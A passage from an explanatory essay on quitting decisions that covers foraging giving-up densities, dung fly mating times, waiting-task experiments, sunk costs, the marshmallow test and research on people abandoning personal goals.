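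Hunger is also difficult to hold steady. Güldener and colleagues restricted the gerbils' food so that they began each session hungry, but the animals ate as they worked. In the second half of a session, they paused longer between pokes and took longer to travel between spouts. The researchers think the gerbils were losing motivation and spending more time on other things, such as grooming. The gerbils also stayed longer in each patch and waited longer after their last find before leaving. A measure of persistence based on visit length would therefore have risen even though the gerbils seemed to want the food less.

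## Field measurements: the food that animals leave behind

Ecologists who study wild animals often measure how much food an animal leaves behind instead of timing its visits. The amount left shows how fast the animal was still finding food when it quit.

The American ecologist Joel Brown set out the method in *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition* (1988). He mixed 3 grams of millet seeds into 3 litres of sifted soil in an aluminium tray, let wild rodents dig in it for a night or a day, and measured what remained. The amount of food left in a patch when the forager leaves is called the giving-up density. The soil is essential because it makes each seed harder to find than the last, so the animal finds food more slowly as the tray empties.

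Brown's trays attracted four species of seed-eating rodent in Arizona: a pocket mouse, a kangaroo rat and two ground squirrels. He identified the visitors by their footprints. Giving-up densities differed consistently between species, and between trays under bushes and trays in the open.

### Why an animal leaves food in a tray

Brown's condition for leaving is

H = C + P + MOC

H is the animal's harvest rate when it leaves, and C is the energy it uses to forage. P is the extra harvest rate that would just compensate it for the risk of being killed, and MOC is the missed opportunity cost, Brown's name for opportunity cost. All four must be in the same units, such as grams of seed per minute. If C and P are zero and the only alternative is to feed elsewhere, the condition reduces to the marginal value theorem.

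Suppose two equally hungry mice each find a tray with 3 grams of seed. One tray is under a bush and the other is in the open, where owls hunt. Each mouse harvests 0.2 grams a minute for every gram still in its tray, so it starts at 0.6 grams a minute and slows down as the tray empties. Digging uses energy worth 0.04 grams of seed a minute, and each mouse gives up another 0.06 grams a minute that it could have gained elsewhere. The danger is equivalent to losing 0.02 grams a minute under the bush and 0.10 in the open.

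The mouse under the bush should leave when its harvest rate falls to 0.12 grams a minute, which happens after about 8 minutes, with 0.6 grams left. The mouse in the open should leave at 0.20 grams a minute, after about 5.5 minutes, with 1 gram left. Brown takes the wish for food as given and uses the point at which an animal quits to measure its foraging costs, whereas an observer who scored persistence would rate the second mouse as less motivated. The extra 0.4 grams left in the open tray correspond to a harvest rate of 0.08 grams a minute, which is exactly the difference in danger between the two trays.

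A single tray gives only the total cost. The harvest rate of 0.12 grams a minute under the bush could come from any mixture of effort, danger and missed opportunities elsewhere. To isolate danger, researchers compare identical trays in different places. *Shrub cover homogenizes small mammals' activity and perceived predation risk*, a study in the savannas of Eswatini, gives the usual justification that identical trays equalise opportunity costs across the landscape. This is reasonable for trays that the same animal can reach, but less so for trays in different territories. A mouse with plenty of food at home might give up an extra 0.08 grams a minute by visiting a safe tray. It would then leave 1 gram there too, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the place was dangerous.

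Comparing species is also difficult. If a kangaroo rat finds seeds twice as fast as a mouse at every density and has the same costs, it will leave half as much food, even if it is no hungrier or braver. Brown used this effect to study which species foraged most efficiently in which places.

Morris and Mukherjee note that ecologists also use foraging behaviour to estimate the quality of a habitat and how many animals it can support. All these uses depend on the animal wanting the food. An animal with no interest in millet would leave 3 grams in both trays, and someone who saw only one tray might attribute the leftovers to fear of owls. Comparing the trays helps, because an animal that eats more under cover than in the open must want the food at least enough to take it when it is safe.

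### Ground squirrels in a busy park

Ortiz‐Jimenez, Conroy and colleagues (2025) used the method on a larger scale in *Human presence shifts the landscape of fear for a free‐living mammal*, a study of California ground squirrels in an old walnut grove beside a popular hiking trail. They set out about 100 plates on a grid, 10 metres apart, each with 5 grams of millet in 2 litres of sand. They ran three four-hour trials in the summer of 2019 and three in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Observers identified individual squirrels by marks on their fur and timed their visits. They saw 241 squirrels in all.

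The squirrels left an average of 2.31 grams of food on a plate in 2019 and 2.20 grams in 2020. In both years they left more on plates further from a burrow, where they would have had a longer run to escape a predator. On a scale from −1 to 1, the net effect of distance was 0.33 in 2019 and 0.15 in 2020.

In 2019, squirrels left less food in places that people and dogs visited often, with a net effect of −0.17. Ortiz‐Jimenez and colleagues think that people may have kept birds of prey away. In 2020, when people and dogs were more concentrated in one part of the grove, their effect became slightly positive, at 0.09, and the effect of birds of prey rose from almost nothing to 0.11. The researchers conclude that the squirrels had lost some of the protection that people gave them. They use "fear" to mean avoidance of perceived risk, and make no claim about what the squirrels felt.

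This explanation fits the data, but two summers of data aren't enough to establish it. Squirrel density doubled between the two years, and other things about the grove may have changed. The researchers also expected squirrels to feel less safe where vegetation was low, but in 2020 the squirrels left more food where there was more ground cover.

The study also shows why the choice of measure matters. On average, visits lasted 1.5 times as long in 2020 as in 2019, but the amount of food left hardly changed. A researcher who measured only visit length might have concluded that the squirrels had become keener on millet.

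### How hunger changes the cost of danger

Brown's method takes the wish for food as given, but the strength of that wish affects the answer. An animal can't eat safety, so its danger has to be converted into food:

P = (chance of being killed per minute × value of staying alive) / value of a gram of food

If a mouse gets so hungry that each gram of food is worth twice as much to it, while the value of staying alive is unchanged, P halves. The owl is as dangerous as before, but half as much food now compensates the mouse for the risk. The value in grams of the missed opportunity also halves if that opportunity is something like repairing a burrow, but stays the same if it is food elsewhere.

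The table applies this to the two trays, with food elsewhere as the missed opportunity.

| Value of food | Tray | Cost of danger (grams a minute) | Harvest rate at departure (grams a minute) | Food left (grams) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Under the bush | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary | In the open | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Doubled | Under the bush | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Doubled | In the open | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

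Hunger halves the difference between the trays, from 0.4 grams to 0.2. Someone who assumed that the mice were as hungry as before would wrongly conclude that the open ground had become half as dangerous. But both ordinary and hungry mice leave more food in the open, so researchers can still tell which place is riskier if animals in the same state visit both.

Kotler (1997), in *Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment*, tested the effect of hunger on gerbils in a large outdoor aviary. The gerbils left more food in the trays when he gave them dishes of extra seeds, and also when barn owls were present. Gerbils given extra seeds responded more strongly to cover that night, and to owls the following night, than those without. On the first night, they could have left the trays sooner because they were fuller, because the dishes gave them a better alternative, or both. Their stronger response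 to owls the next night is easier to explain by how well fed they were. Kotler concluded that the cost of predation depends on the animal's state, and that the results supported Brown's model best of the four he tested.

The squirrels may have been in different states in the two summers. If crowding made them hungrier in 2020, hunger could help explain why distance from a burrow mattered less that year, but not why birds of prey mattered more.

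An animal can also respond to danger by staying in the tray but stopping to look around. Brown (1999), in *Vigilance, Patch Use and Habitat Selection*, distinguishes this from leaving early. Suppose a mouse in the open spends a fifth of its time looking for owls, and this makes it safe enough to stay until its harvest rate falls to 0.12 grams a minute, as the mouse under the bush does. It harvests 0.16 grams a minute for every gram in the tray, so it will leave 0.75 grams instead of 0.6. Leaving early would also leave more food, so to tell the two responses apart, a researcher has to measure how fast animals harvest at a given density of food, as well as how much they leave.

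### Shared trays and mistaken beliefs

Several animals may use a tray before anyone weighs the seeds. *Linking Foraging Decisions to Residential Yard Bird Composition*, a study of garden birds, points out that the final amount reflects only the decision of the last species to visit. If a well-fed mouse leaves 1 gram and a hungry one then reduces it to 0.75 grams, the final weight doesn't show where the first mouse stopped. Trays used by several animals therefore tend to reflect the choice of whichever visitor was willing to work for the lowest return.

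To get around this, the bird researchers filmed the trays and counted pecks. If the amount of seed a bird eats is proportional to its pecks, they can work backwards from the final weight to estimate what each bird left. For example, if 1 gram is left and the last bird ate an estimated 0.4 grams, the previous bird would have left 1.4 grams. The estimate will be less accurate if birds need more pecks per seed as the tray empties.

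Ortiz‐Jimenez and colleagues dealt with the problem by recording every squirrel's visits. An average of just over two squirrels visited each plate, but some plates had none and one had 19. In 2020, the number of visitors had the largest net effect on the food left, at −0.48. Much of the variation between plates therefore came from how many squirrels arrived, and a squirrel's decision to visit a plate is different from its decision about when to leave. An unvisited plate involves no quitting decision, unless a squirrel saw it and judged it too dangerous.

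Animals also act on their beliefs about the food and the alternatives, and those beliefs may be wrong. Parker, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions*, tried to change those beliefs without changing the food. They worked with wild house mice in nine outdoor enclosures in Australia, each with about 10 to 12 mice. Trays stood either in vegetation or on mown strips, and held 20 sunflower kernels or 20 barley seeds in sand. The researchers put a ball of peanut butter, oats and honey beside some trays, in a steel shaker with a mesh lid, so that the mice could smell it but not eat it.

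Without this decoy, the odds of food remaining were 97% higher in the open trays than in the sheltered ones. The decoy cut the odds in the open trays by 51% and made almost no difference in the sheltered ones. Parker and colleagues conclude that the smell of good food made the mice expect less from foraging elsewhere, so they accepted more risk where they were.

The experiment is good evidence that food an animal can't reach can change how much it leaves, although the evidence was weaker when the researchers included enclosures without decoys. Their explanation is less certain. They argue that the decoy didn't simply attract mice, because that should have reduced the food left in every tray. But in Brown's equation, a lower missed opportunity cost should also reduce the food left in every tray. Halving it in the earlier example, from 0.06 to 0.03 grams a minute, would reduce the food left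 by 0.15 grams in both trays. Parker and colleagues reply that missed opportunities already mattered little in the sheltered trays, because the alternatives to them were worse. More mice may also have visited the open trays, or the smell may have made open ground seem safer, and counting the seeds left in the morning can't distinguish between these explanations.

The mice also left less food on the second night, when the odds of food remaining were 35% lower than on the first, although the researchers had put out the same amount. The mice may have learned where the trays were or how much food they held. Refilling trays in the same place often causes this problem, because animals come to know the trays better than they know most natural food.

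Since 1988, researchers have extended Brown's equation with terms for toxins in the food, the risk of injury and the value of information. Each term represents something that really does harm or benefit some animals. But with enough terms to choose from, a researcher could explain any amount of leftover food after the fact, just as someone could redescribe any failure as loyalty to a higher goal. The method is most convincing when separate evidence supports the explanation, such as Kotler's owls or the measured distance to a burrow.

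### Dung flies and the length of copulation

The British biologist Geoff Parker instead measured the gains and costs first, and used them to predict when an animal should stop. He studied the yellow dung fly, whose males gather on fresh cattle dung and compete for females that come to lay eggs. The longer a male copulates, the more of the female's eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. He then guards her while she lays, and has to find another female before he can mate again. In the patch model, copulating counts as time in the patch, and guarding and searching count as travel time.

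*How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications* (Parker, 2021) describes how Parker measured the gain from copulation. He irradiated some males so that their sperm could still fertilise eggs but the eggs would not hatch. When a female mated with an irradiated male and a normal one, Parker could tell from the eggs that failed to hatch how many the irradiated male had fertilised. The last male to mate fertilised, on average, over 80% of the eggs still to be laid, and a male's share rose with the length of copulation. Parker also estimated that males in his study population fertilised 0.23 eggs for each minute they spent on reproduction. Under the marginal value theorem, a male should stop copulating roughly when another minute would add fewer than 0.23 fertilised eggs.

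Accounts of this work usually give a predicted copulation time of about 40 minutes and an observed average of about 36. Parker gives no figures in his history and describes the observed duration more cautiously as "in the general area predicted". If the usual figures are right, males stop about 10% earlier than predicted. For a gain curve that flattens exponentially, as in the example of the bird and the tree, stopping at 36 minutes instead of 40 would lower a male's average rate by less than 1%.

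Large males copulate for less time than small ones. Someone who judged desire by persistence would have to say that they care less about mating. Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, report that larger males also transfer sperm faster, and that the two differences cancel out. If c is the rate of transfer and t the length of copulation, the share of eggs a male fertilises is

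1 − e^(−ct)

The product ct is about 2.2 for males of all sizes, so each fertilises about 89% of the eggs. Putting this gain curve into the marginal value theorem gives

e^(ct) = 1 + ct + cT

where T is the time between copulations. The best value of ct therefore depends only on cT. Suppose a large male transfers sperm 1.5 times as fast as a small one and needs two-thirds of the time between copulations. Both have the same cT, so the large male should copulate for two-thirds as long and fertilise the same share of eggs.

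The calculation assumes that a male always has enough sperm and unlimited time. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* describes a later model in which males do the best they can over a single day, given their sperm reserves, how often they meet females, and the time of day. A male near the end of the day may have little to gain by leaving, like the bird that reaches its last tree just before dark. But this model also predicts that larger males should copulate for longer, the opposite of what Charnov and Parker report.

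## Experiments on waiting and on sunk costs

A male dung fly fertilises a few more eggs with every minute he stays, but a commuter at a bus stop gains nothing until the bus comes, and she may not know when that will be. If she waits 15 minutes and then takes a taxi, although she could have taken one at the start, she seems to have contradicted herself. Psychologists have usually attributed such reversals to unstable preferences or a failure of self-control.

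The psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable offer another explanation in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012). If the commuter doesn't know how long the delay will be, the time she has already waited is evidence about how much is left. A bus that is 15 minutes late may have broken down, so she can be right to change her mind even if she wants to get home as much as before.

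### When a long wait predicts a longer one

Whether a reward gets closer as time passes depends on how long delays tend to be. McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, compared two patterns of delay. In one, every length up to 12 seconds was equally likely. The other was heavy-tailed, with mostly short delays and a few very long ones. Half lasted less than 3.6 seconds, and a quarter lasted between 15.9 and 90 seconds.

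The table, calculated from the two patterns, gives the prospects of someone whose reward hasn't come yet.

| Seconds waited so far | 12-second limit: average wait still to come | 12-second limit: chance of reward in the next second | Heavy-tailed: average wait still to come | Heavy-tailed: chance of reward in the next second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 s | 8% | 13 s | 29% |
| 2 | 5 s | 10% | 19 s | 12% |
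| 4 | 4 s | 13% | 22 s | 8% |
| 8 | 2 s | 25% | 24 s | 5% |

Quitting after 8 seconds would be foolish when the delay is limited to 12 seconds, because the reward will certainly come within the next four. But when delays are heavy-tailed, a person who has waited 8 seconds is probably in one of the long delays, and her prospects are worse than when she started.

McGuire and Kable point out that heavy-tailed waiting times tend to arise when fast and slow processes are mixed. Most people answer an email either quickly or after a long delay, so after a week of silence, a reply the next day is less likely than it was on the first day. People seem to understand this. McGuire and Kable report in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* (2013) that in several familiar situations, people who imagined having waited longer predicted a longer remaining wait.

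### Calculating the best quitting time

A longer expected wait isn't enough reason to quit, since the person may have nothing better to do. The experiments offer an alternative by letting her give up on one reward and start waiting for another. Her quitting time is the moment she stops waiting for a reward that hasn't come, and her task is to find the quitting time that earns the most per second.

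Lempert, McGuire and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, used a version in which a token on a screen started out worthless and became worth 10¢ after a random delay. Participants could sell it at any time, and the next token appeared two seconds later. If a person always quits at time t, her average return in dollars per second is

R(t) = 0.10p / [τp + t(1 − p) + 2]

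Here p is the share of delays shorter than t, and τ is the average length of those delays. The numerator is her expected earnings from a token, and the denominator is the expected number of seconds she spends on it. Their ratio is the same kind of average rate that Oaten's forager maximizes.

In one condition, delays were equally likely to be any length up to 20 seconds. Someone who always waits gets every reward after an average of 10 seconds, so she earns 10¢ every 12 seconds, or 0.83¢ a second. Someone who quits at 10 seconds gets half the rewards, after 5 seconds on average, and earns 5¢ every 9.5 seconds, or 0.53¢ a second. Quitting at 15 seconds earns 0.66¢ a second. The return keeps rising as the quitting time increases to 20 seconds, so the best policy is never to quit.

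In the other condition the delays were heavy-tailed, and the best policy was to quit after 2.22 seconds. A person who used that policy in the condition with the 20-second limit would earn 0.27¢ a second, about a third of the best possible rate.

Lempert and colleagues give the best returns in the two conditions as 83¢ and 93¢ a second. The first is clearly a typo for 0.83¢, and the second should presumably be 0.93¢. At 83¢ a second, a seven-minute block would have paid about $350, but participants earned about $10 from three blocks.

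### How well people adjust

McGuire and Kable's 2011 experiment took place in a New Jersey shopping mall. Forty people, split evenly between two conditions, had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. They could wait for a light to go out, which happened after a random delay and earned them 15¢, or take 1¢ at any time and move on to another light.

An experimenter can't always observe how long someone is willing to wait. A participant who quits after 6 seconds has shown her limit on that trial, but if the reward comes after 2 seconds, the experimenter learns only that she would have waited at least that long. McGuire and Kable therefore used survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each length of delay, they took only the trials scheduled to last longer and calculated how often the participant was still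 waiting. Adding these proportions over an 11-second period gives her average willingness to wait.

The median participant was willing to wait 9.7 of the 11 seconds when delays had a 12-second limit, but only 3.3 when delays were heavy-tailed. The difference began to appear within about a minute. With the limit, the median participant earned $10.69 out of a possible total of about $11.25, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that waiting is a struggle.

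People did much less well with heavy-tailed delays. The median participant earned $7.29, but quitting at about 2 seconds would have earned about $11.40. By the same formula, always waiting would have earned about $6.00, so the median participant achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over that policy. The short average wait also combines two opposite errors. People sometimes took the 1¢ immediately, which is a poor policy in either condition. When they waited at least a second, they were typically willing to go on for 7.4 seconds, more than three times as long as they should have.

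Lempert and colleagues tested the common view that waiting takes willpower and that stress weakens willpower. Half of their 120 participants held an arm in ice water for three minutes, which raised their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, but had no detectable effect on how long they waited. Both groups waited about six seconds longer in the condition where waiting was worthwhile. In an exploratory analysis of 36 people whose cortisol rose, those with a small rise adjusted their waiting best and those with a large rise worst, but Lempert and colleagues advise caution because they hadn't planned this analysis.

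How long people waited in the task was also unrelated to how impulsive they said they were, or how good they said they were at deferring gratification in everyday life. The questionnaires may be poor measures, and a few seconds' wait for 10¢ may have little in common with keeping to a diet. But ranking people's self-control by these waiting times would give a different order from ranking it by their own reports.

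*Test-retest reliability of task-based measures of voluntary persistence* notes, however, that people vary substantially both in how long they initially wait and in how flexibly they adjust when delays change. Someone who waits a long time in every condition and someone who does so only when it is worthwhile can look identical in a condition that rewards patience.

### A sweet drink and a shorter wait

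In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* (Fung, Bode and Murawski, 2017), fifty participants who had eaten nothing for four hours did five-minute blocks that alternated between delays with the 12-second limit and heavy-tailed delays. The colour of the token showed which kind of delay applied. At any given moment in a wait, participants were about three times as likely to quit when the delays were heavy-tailed.

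Fung and colleagues attribute this to the higher rate of reward in the heavy-tailed blocks, since waiting forgoes more money when there is more to earn. But the best policy earned about $5.70 in those blocks and $5.58 in the others, a difference of 2%, while the best quitting time fell from 12 seconds to 2.13 seconds. The shape of the delay distribution changed far more than the rate of reward, so it is the more likely explanation.

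They also gave some participants a sweet drink containing carbohydrate in the middle of the session, and others water. With the 12-second limit, those who had the sweet drink were 26% more likely to quit at any given moment, and with heavy-tailed delays they were 12% more likely. Fung and colleagues had predicted this from foraging theory. A wait of unknown length is a kind of gamble, and the yellow-eyed juncos described earlier gambled when they were short of food and played safe when they weren't.

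This makes it hard to interpret persistence as desire for the reward. The participants were working for money, and a little carbohydrate shouldn't make money less useful. The sweet-drink group quit more readily, but earned about as much as the other group with the 12-second limit and about 9% more with heavy-tailed delays. Only 23 people in the analysis had the sweet drink, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

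### Over-persistence in people with and without depression

In *When to quit*, Tsypes, McGuire and Dombrovski (2026) did not find that depressed people simply gave up waiting sooner, even though depression often involves a loss of interest and energy. The study included 277 adults aged 42 to 92. Of these, 209 had depression and formed three groups according to whether they had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. The other 68 had no history of psychiatric illness.

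The delay in this version was 1, 2, 3 or 20 seconds, each equally likely, though participants weren't told this. If no reward has come after 3 seconds, the delay must be 20 seconds, so 17 seconds remain. Not counting the small payment for quitting, a person who always quits at 3 seconds gets a large reward every 5.7 seconds on average, while a person who always waits gets one every 8.5 seconds. Someone who quits and starts again can expect to collect three large rewards in the 17 seconds it would take to wait out the long delay.

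All four groups tended to wait too long. When participants started waiting and then gave up, they quit after a median of about 4.5 seconds, and 60% of these decisions came after 3 seconds. On trials where they waited at all, people without depression waited an average of 2.2 seconds too long, while the three depressed groups averaged between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds too long. In the main statistical analysis, two of the depressed groups persisted significantly longer than the people without depression, and the third fell in between.

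This extra persistence lowered people's earnings and is not evidence that they wanted the money more. Tsypes and colleagues suggest that depression makes it harder to keep reassessing whether a wait is still worthwhile, though they also mention that it may change how people value time. Fourteen participants never moved the cursor. Because doing nothing counts as waiting in this task, someone who had stopped taking part would get the highest possible score for persistence. The main findings held when the researchers excluded these participants.

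An earlier experiment points the other way. *Multiple Facets of Value-Based Decision Making in Major Depressive Disorder* (Mukherjee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared 64 people with depression and 64 without. When it was best to wait for every reward, the depressed participants were willing to wait slightly less, 13.8 seconds out of 16 compared with 14.7. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. When it was best to quit after 5 seconds, both groups were willing to wait nearly 13. Everyone started with the block that rewarded patience, so they may have carried the habit over.

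Tsypes and colleagues think the two results together suggest that depressed people adjust less well to the delays they face, and so wait too long in one setting and too little in another. If depression only made people want the money less, they should have quit sooner in both studies. Tsypes and colleagues' interpretation rests partly on Mukherjee's weaker result, and no one has yet shown both errors in the same patients.

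### The marshmallow test

In the best-known experiments on waiting, the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues offered young children a choice between a small treat now and a better one if they waited for an adult to come back. Many children chose to wait and then gave in. Researchers have generally regarded giving in as a failure of self-control, partly because children who distracted themselves from the treat waited longer.

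But the children didn't know how long the adult would be away, so they were in the same position as the commuter. A child who at first expected a short absence might reasonably conclude after several minutes that it would be a long one. McGuire and Kable (2013) develop this idea into a simple model of the test, in which children with different beliefs about the delay wait for different lengths of time.

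Trust matters for the same reason. Suppose a child thinks there is a 90% chance that the adult will come back with a second marshmallow within the next ten minutes, and a 10% chance that she never will. After five minutes, the child should put the chance that she will return at 82%, and after nine minutes at 47%. A child who starts at 50% should put it at 33% after five minutes and 9% after nine. Even if both children like marshmallows equally and have equal self-control, the second soon has little reason to wait.

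In 2013 Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin varied how far children could trust an adult. Each of 28 children, aged three to five, first did an art project. The adult offered some worn crayons and said she would fetch better art supplies if the child waited. She brought them to half the children, but returned empty-handed and apologised to the rest. The same thing happened with stickers. She then offered each child a marshmallow and promised a second one if the child waited.

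Children with the reliable adult waited 12 minutes on average, and nine of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. Those with the unreliable adult waited 3 minutes on average, and only one of the 14 lasted to the end. The experimenters assigned the children to the two groups at random, so inborn differences in willpower are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The experiment was small, and the broken promises may have upset the children or made them like the adult less, as well as changing their predictions. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* (2018) reports a smaller effect in another group of three- and four-year-olds. They waited an average of 734 seconds in the ordinary version of the test, 535 seconds after failed commitments that had turned out badly, and 394 seconds after failed commitments that had turned out well. Disappointment alone would not explain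 why children waited no longer when the failed commitments had turned out well than when they had turned out badly.

Self-control may still matter. Five of the children with a reliable adult also gave in, and four-year-olds in the 2018 study waited about three minutes longer than three-year-olds. But a child who eats the marshmallow after three minutes may lack patience or may have learned that this adult doesn't keep her word.

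### Costs that are already sunk

People also fail to quit when they should, and a popular explanation is that they can't bear to waste what they have already put in. A sunk cost is time, effort or money that someone has spent and can't recover, so it shouldn't affect whether they carry on.

Biologists once made the mistake of treating sunk costs as a reason to persist. In 1972 Robert Trivers suggested that, of two parents raising young together, the one that has invested less is more tempted to desert because it has less to lose. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle objected in 1976 that natural selection should favour parents that respond to future costs and benefits, regardless of what they have already spent. They compared the mistake to arguing that governments should keep paying for the supersonic airliner Concorde because they had already spent so much on it, and biologists came to call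 it the Concorde fallacy.

Past investment can still be a good guide to what an animal should do, because a larger past investment often means a smaller remaining cost. Suppose one chick has been fed for 30 days and needs 10 more, while another has been fed for 10 and needs 30. A parent that can save only one should choose the older chick, if the two are otherwise equally valuable, because it needs 20 fewer days of feeding. An observer might mistake this choice for the sunk-cost fallacy. To show that an animal responds to the sunk cost itself, an experimenter has to keep the remaining cost and benefit the same.

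Dawkins and Jane Brockmann found a possible case in 1980. Female digger wasps stock burrows with paralysed katydids, a kind of bush cricket, as food for their young, and two wasps sometimes fight over the same burrow. How long a wasp fought depended on how many katydids she had brought herself, although the winner could use all the katydids in the burrow. Dawkins and Brockmann suggested that this might be the best a wasp can do if she can keep track of her own catch but can't assess the total. Her past investment would then be a rough measure of the burrow's value.

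### Theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine being president of an airline. In one version, the company had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar couldn't detect when a competitor brought out a better one. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last million to finish it. In another version, the company had spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee proposed using the last million of the research budget to build one. Only 10 of 60 people agreed.

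The amount still to be spent was a million dollars in both versions, but the prospects may not have seemed equal. A million dollars would plausibly finish a plane that is 90% complete, but people may have doubted that it would pay for an entire one. The president of a company may also have reason to worry about getting a reputation for abandoning projects.

Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment is harder to explain away. When 60 people came to buy season tickets for a university theatre, the experimenters randomly assigned them to pay the full $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, and those who received a discount used 3.3. All of them had come prepared to pay the normal price, so the groups should have been equally keen on the theatre. The price they had paid also didn't change the evening out or what else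 they could have done with that time.

The groups' attendance no longer differed reliably in the second half of the season. In the first half, attendance was a misleading measure of how much people wanted to see the plays, because those who had paid more went more often for a reason unrelated to the plays.

### Mice, rats and people waiting for a reward

In 2018, Brian Sweis and colleagues looked for the same effect in 32 mice, 10 rats and 65 people. The rodents ran around a track with four feeding sites, each with its own flavour of food. At each site, an animal first entered an offer zone, where the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait, up to 30 seconds. It could move on, or enter a wait zone and start the countdown. It could still leave the wait zone at any time, but then it got nothing. People did a similar task on a computer, where they waited for short videos to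 download.

Every subject therefore knew how much of the wait was left. This removed the uncertainty that makes quitting sensible in McGuire and Kable's task and let Sweis and colleagues compare waits with the same time remaining. If only the future matters, an animal with 10 seconds left should be equally likely to stay whether it has just started waiting or has already waited 20 seconds. In all three species, however, the more time a subject had already spent in the wait zone, the more likely it was to stay to the end. Time spent in the offer zone had no such effect, which Sweis and colleagues took to mean that subjects become sensitive to sunk costs only after they commit to waiting.

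In *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, Torben Ott and colleagues (2022) showed that a decision maker that ignores sunk costs can produce the same pattern. This happens if its valuation fluctuates, so that it will wait longer for the same food on some visits than on others. The visits on which it values the food less end early, so those that have already lasted 20 seconds are mostly ones on which it values the food more. Ott and colleagues describe this as a form of attrition bias, the distortion that arises when the subjects who drop out of a study differ from those who stay.

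A simpler example than their model shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a mouse is keen on the food on half its visits, with a 1% chance of leaving in any second, and less keen on the other half, with a 10% chance. These chances stay constant during a visit, so the time the mouse has already spent cannot affect whether it leaves.

- When the wait is 10 seconds and has just begun, half the visits are keen ones. The mouse stays to the end on 90% of those and 35% of the lukewarm ones, or 63% overall.
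- When the wait is 30 seconds and 20 have passed, most of the lukewarm visits are already over, and 87% of those that remain are keen. The mouse stays for the last 10 seconds on 83% of them.

The difference between 63% and 83% arises because, by the later point in the wait, the mouse has already abandoned more of the visits on which it cared less. An experimenter who compared the two percentages would wrongly conclude that the mouse honours sunk costs.

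This explanation may also account for the absence of the effect in the offer zone. An animal that hesitates there for a long time may be close to indifferent, so a long hesitation wouldn't single out visits on which the animal especially wants the reward, as a long wait does.

Ott and colleagues established that the pattern doesn't by itself prove that animals are sensitive to sunk costs, though they may still be. In a later analysis, several of the original researchers reported that the effect depends on what information subjects have about the time they have spent and the time remaining. We would expect this if subjects take the time spent into account, and filtering explains it less obviously.

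An experimenter could prevent the filtering by shutting the animal in the wait zone for a random period before letting it leave. No visit could end during that period, so half of the visits would still be keen ones however long it lasted. The mouse in the example would then stay for the last 10 seconds 63% of the time, whether it had already waited 20 seconds or none. If real mice still stayed more often after a longer confinement, filtering couldn't be the reason. The theatre experiment already avoids filtering, because chance determined what people paid after they had all decided to buy.

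Changing the delays can help identify a person's motive, which quitting early or persisting is not enough to establish. Suppose two people in McGuire and Kable's heavy-tailed condition both quit after two seconds, one because she is trying to earn as much as she can and the other because he is bored and clicking through the task. If the experimenter switches to delays with a 12-second limit, the one who wants the money should learn to wait, while the bored one will probably keep quitting. The opposite change can distinguish between two people who always wait under the 12-second limit, one because she wants the money and the other because he has stopped paying attention. When the delays become heavy-tailed, she should start to quit, while he will go on waiting.

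## Surveys and long-term studies of people who give up personal goals

Experimenters can change the delays in a waiting task to find out why people quit, but they can't do the same with someone's marriage or hopes of becoming a doctor. Psychologists mostly study goals like these through questionnaires, diaries and surveys repeated with the same people months or years later. People can then report that they still want something they have stopped trying to get.

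Much of this research goes back to the psychologist Eric Klinger, who in 1975 described how people respond to obstacles to a goal they are committed to. Kappes and Schattke (2022), in *You have to let go sometimes*, summarise his account as a cycle of four phases. People first try harder and want the goal more (invigoration). If that doesn't work, they become angry and frustrated (aggression), then sad and resigned (depression), and eventually they commit themselves to something new (recovery). If Klinger is right, effort can rise as the chances of success fall, so a burst of persistence may come shortly before someone gives up.

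### Measuring how easily people let go

Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues (2003), in *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals*, introduced the questionnaire that most later studies use. Its standard form asks people what they do if they "have to stop pursuing an important goal". Four items cover goal disengagement, which in this field means withdrawing effort and commitment from a goal. Six cover goal reengagement, which means finding new goals and starting work on them.

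Among 115 American undergraduates, those who found it easier to give up goals reported less stress and fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems. Those who readily took up new goals reported the same benefits and a stronger sense of purpose. Students who found both difficult were the most stressed.

The pattern was different among 58 older adults in Montreal. Those who let go of goals easily but had trouble finding new ones had the lowest emotional well-being. This makes sense in foraging terms, because leaving a poor patch helps only if there is somewhere better to go. But the sample was small, and among those who let go easily, the link between finding new goals and well-being fell just short of statistical significance.

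The questionnaire's items describe someone who "has to stop" pursuing a goal, so they measure how well she copes with losing it rather than how well she judges when to quit. Dickson, Moberly and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Fluency, Pessimism and Disengagement in Depression*, point out that in daily life people often can't tell whether a goal is impossible. A high score could therefore come from someone who is good at giving up hopeless goals or from someone who gives up every difficult one.

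Wrosch and colleagues also asked the undergraduates about particular goals they had given up in the past five years. The general score correlated at only 0.25 with how easy they remembered it being to let those goals go, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. *Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (2013) distinguishes a person's usual response to obstacles from her response to a specific one, and finds that both appear related to psychological adjustment.

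### The combined evidence on well-being

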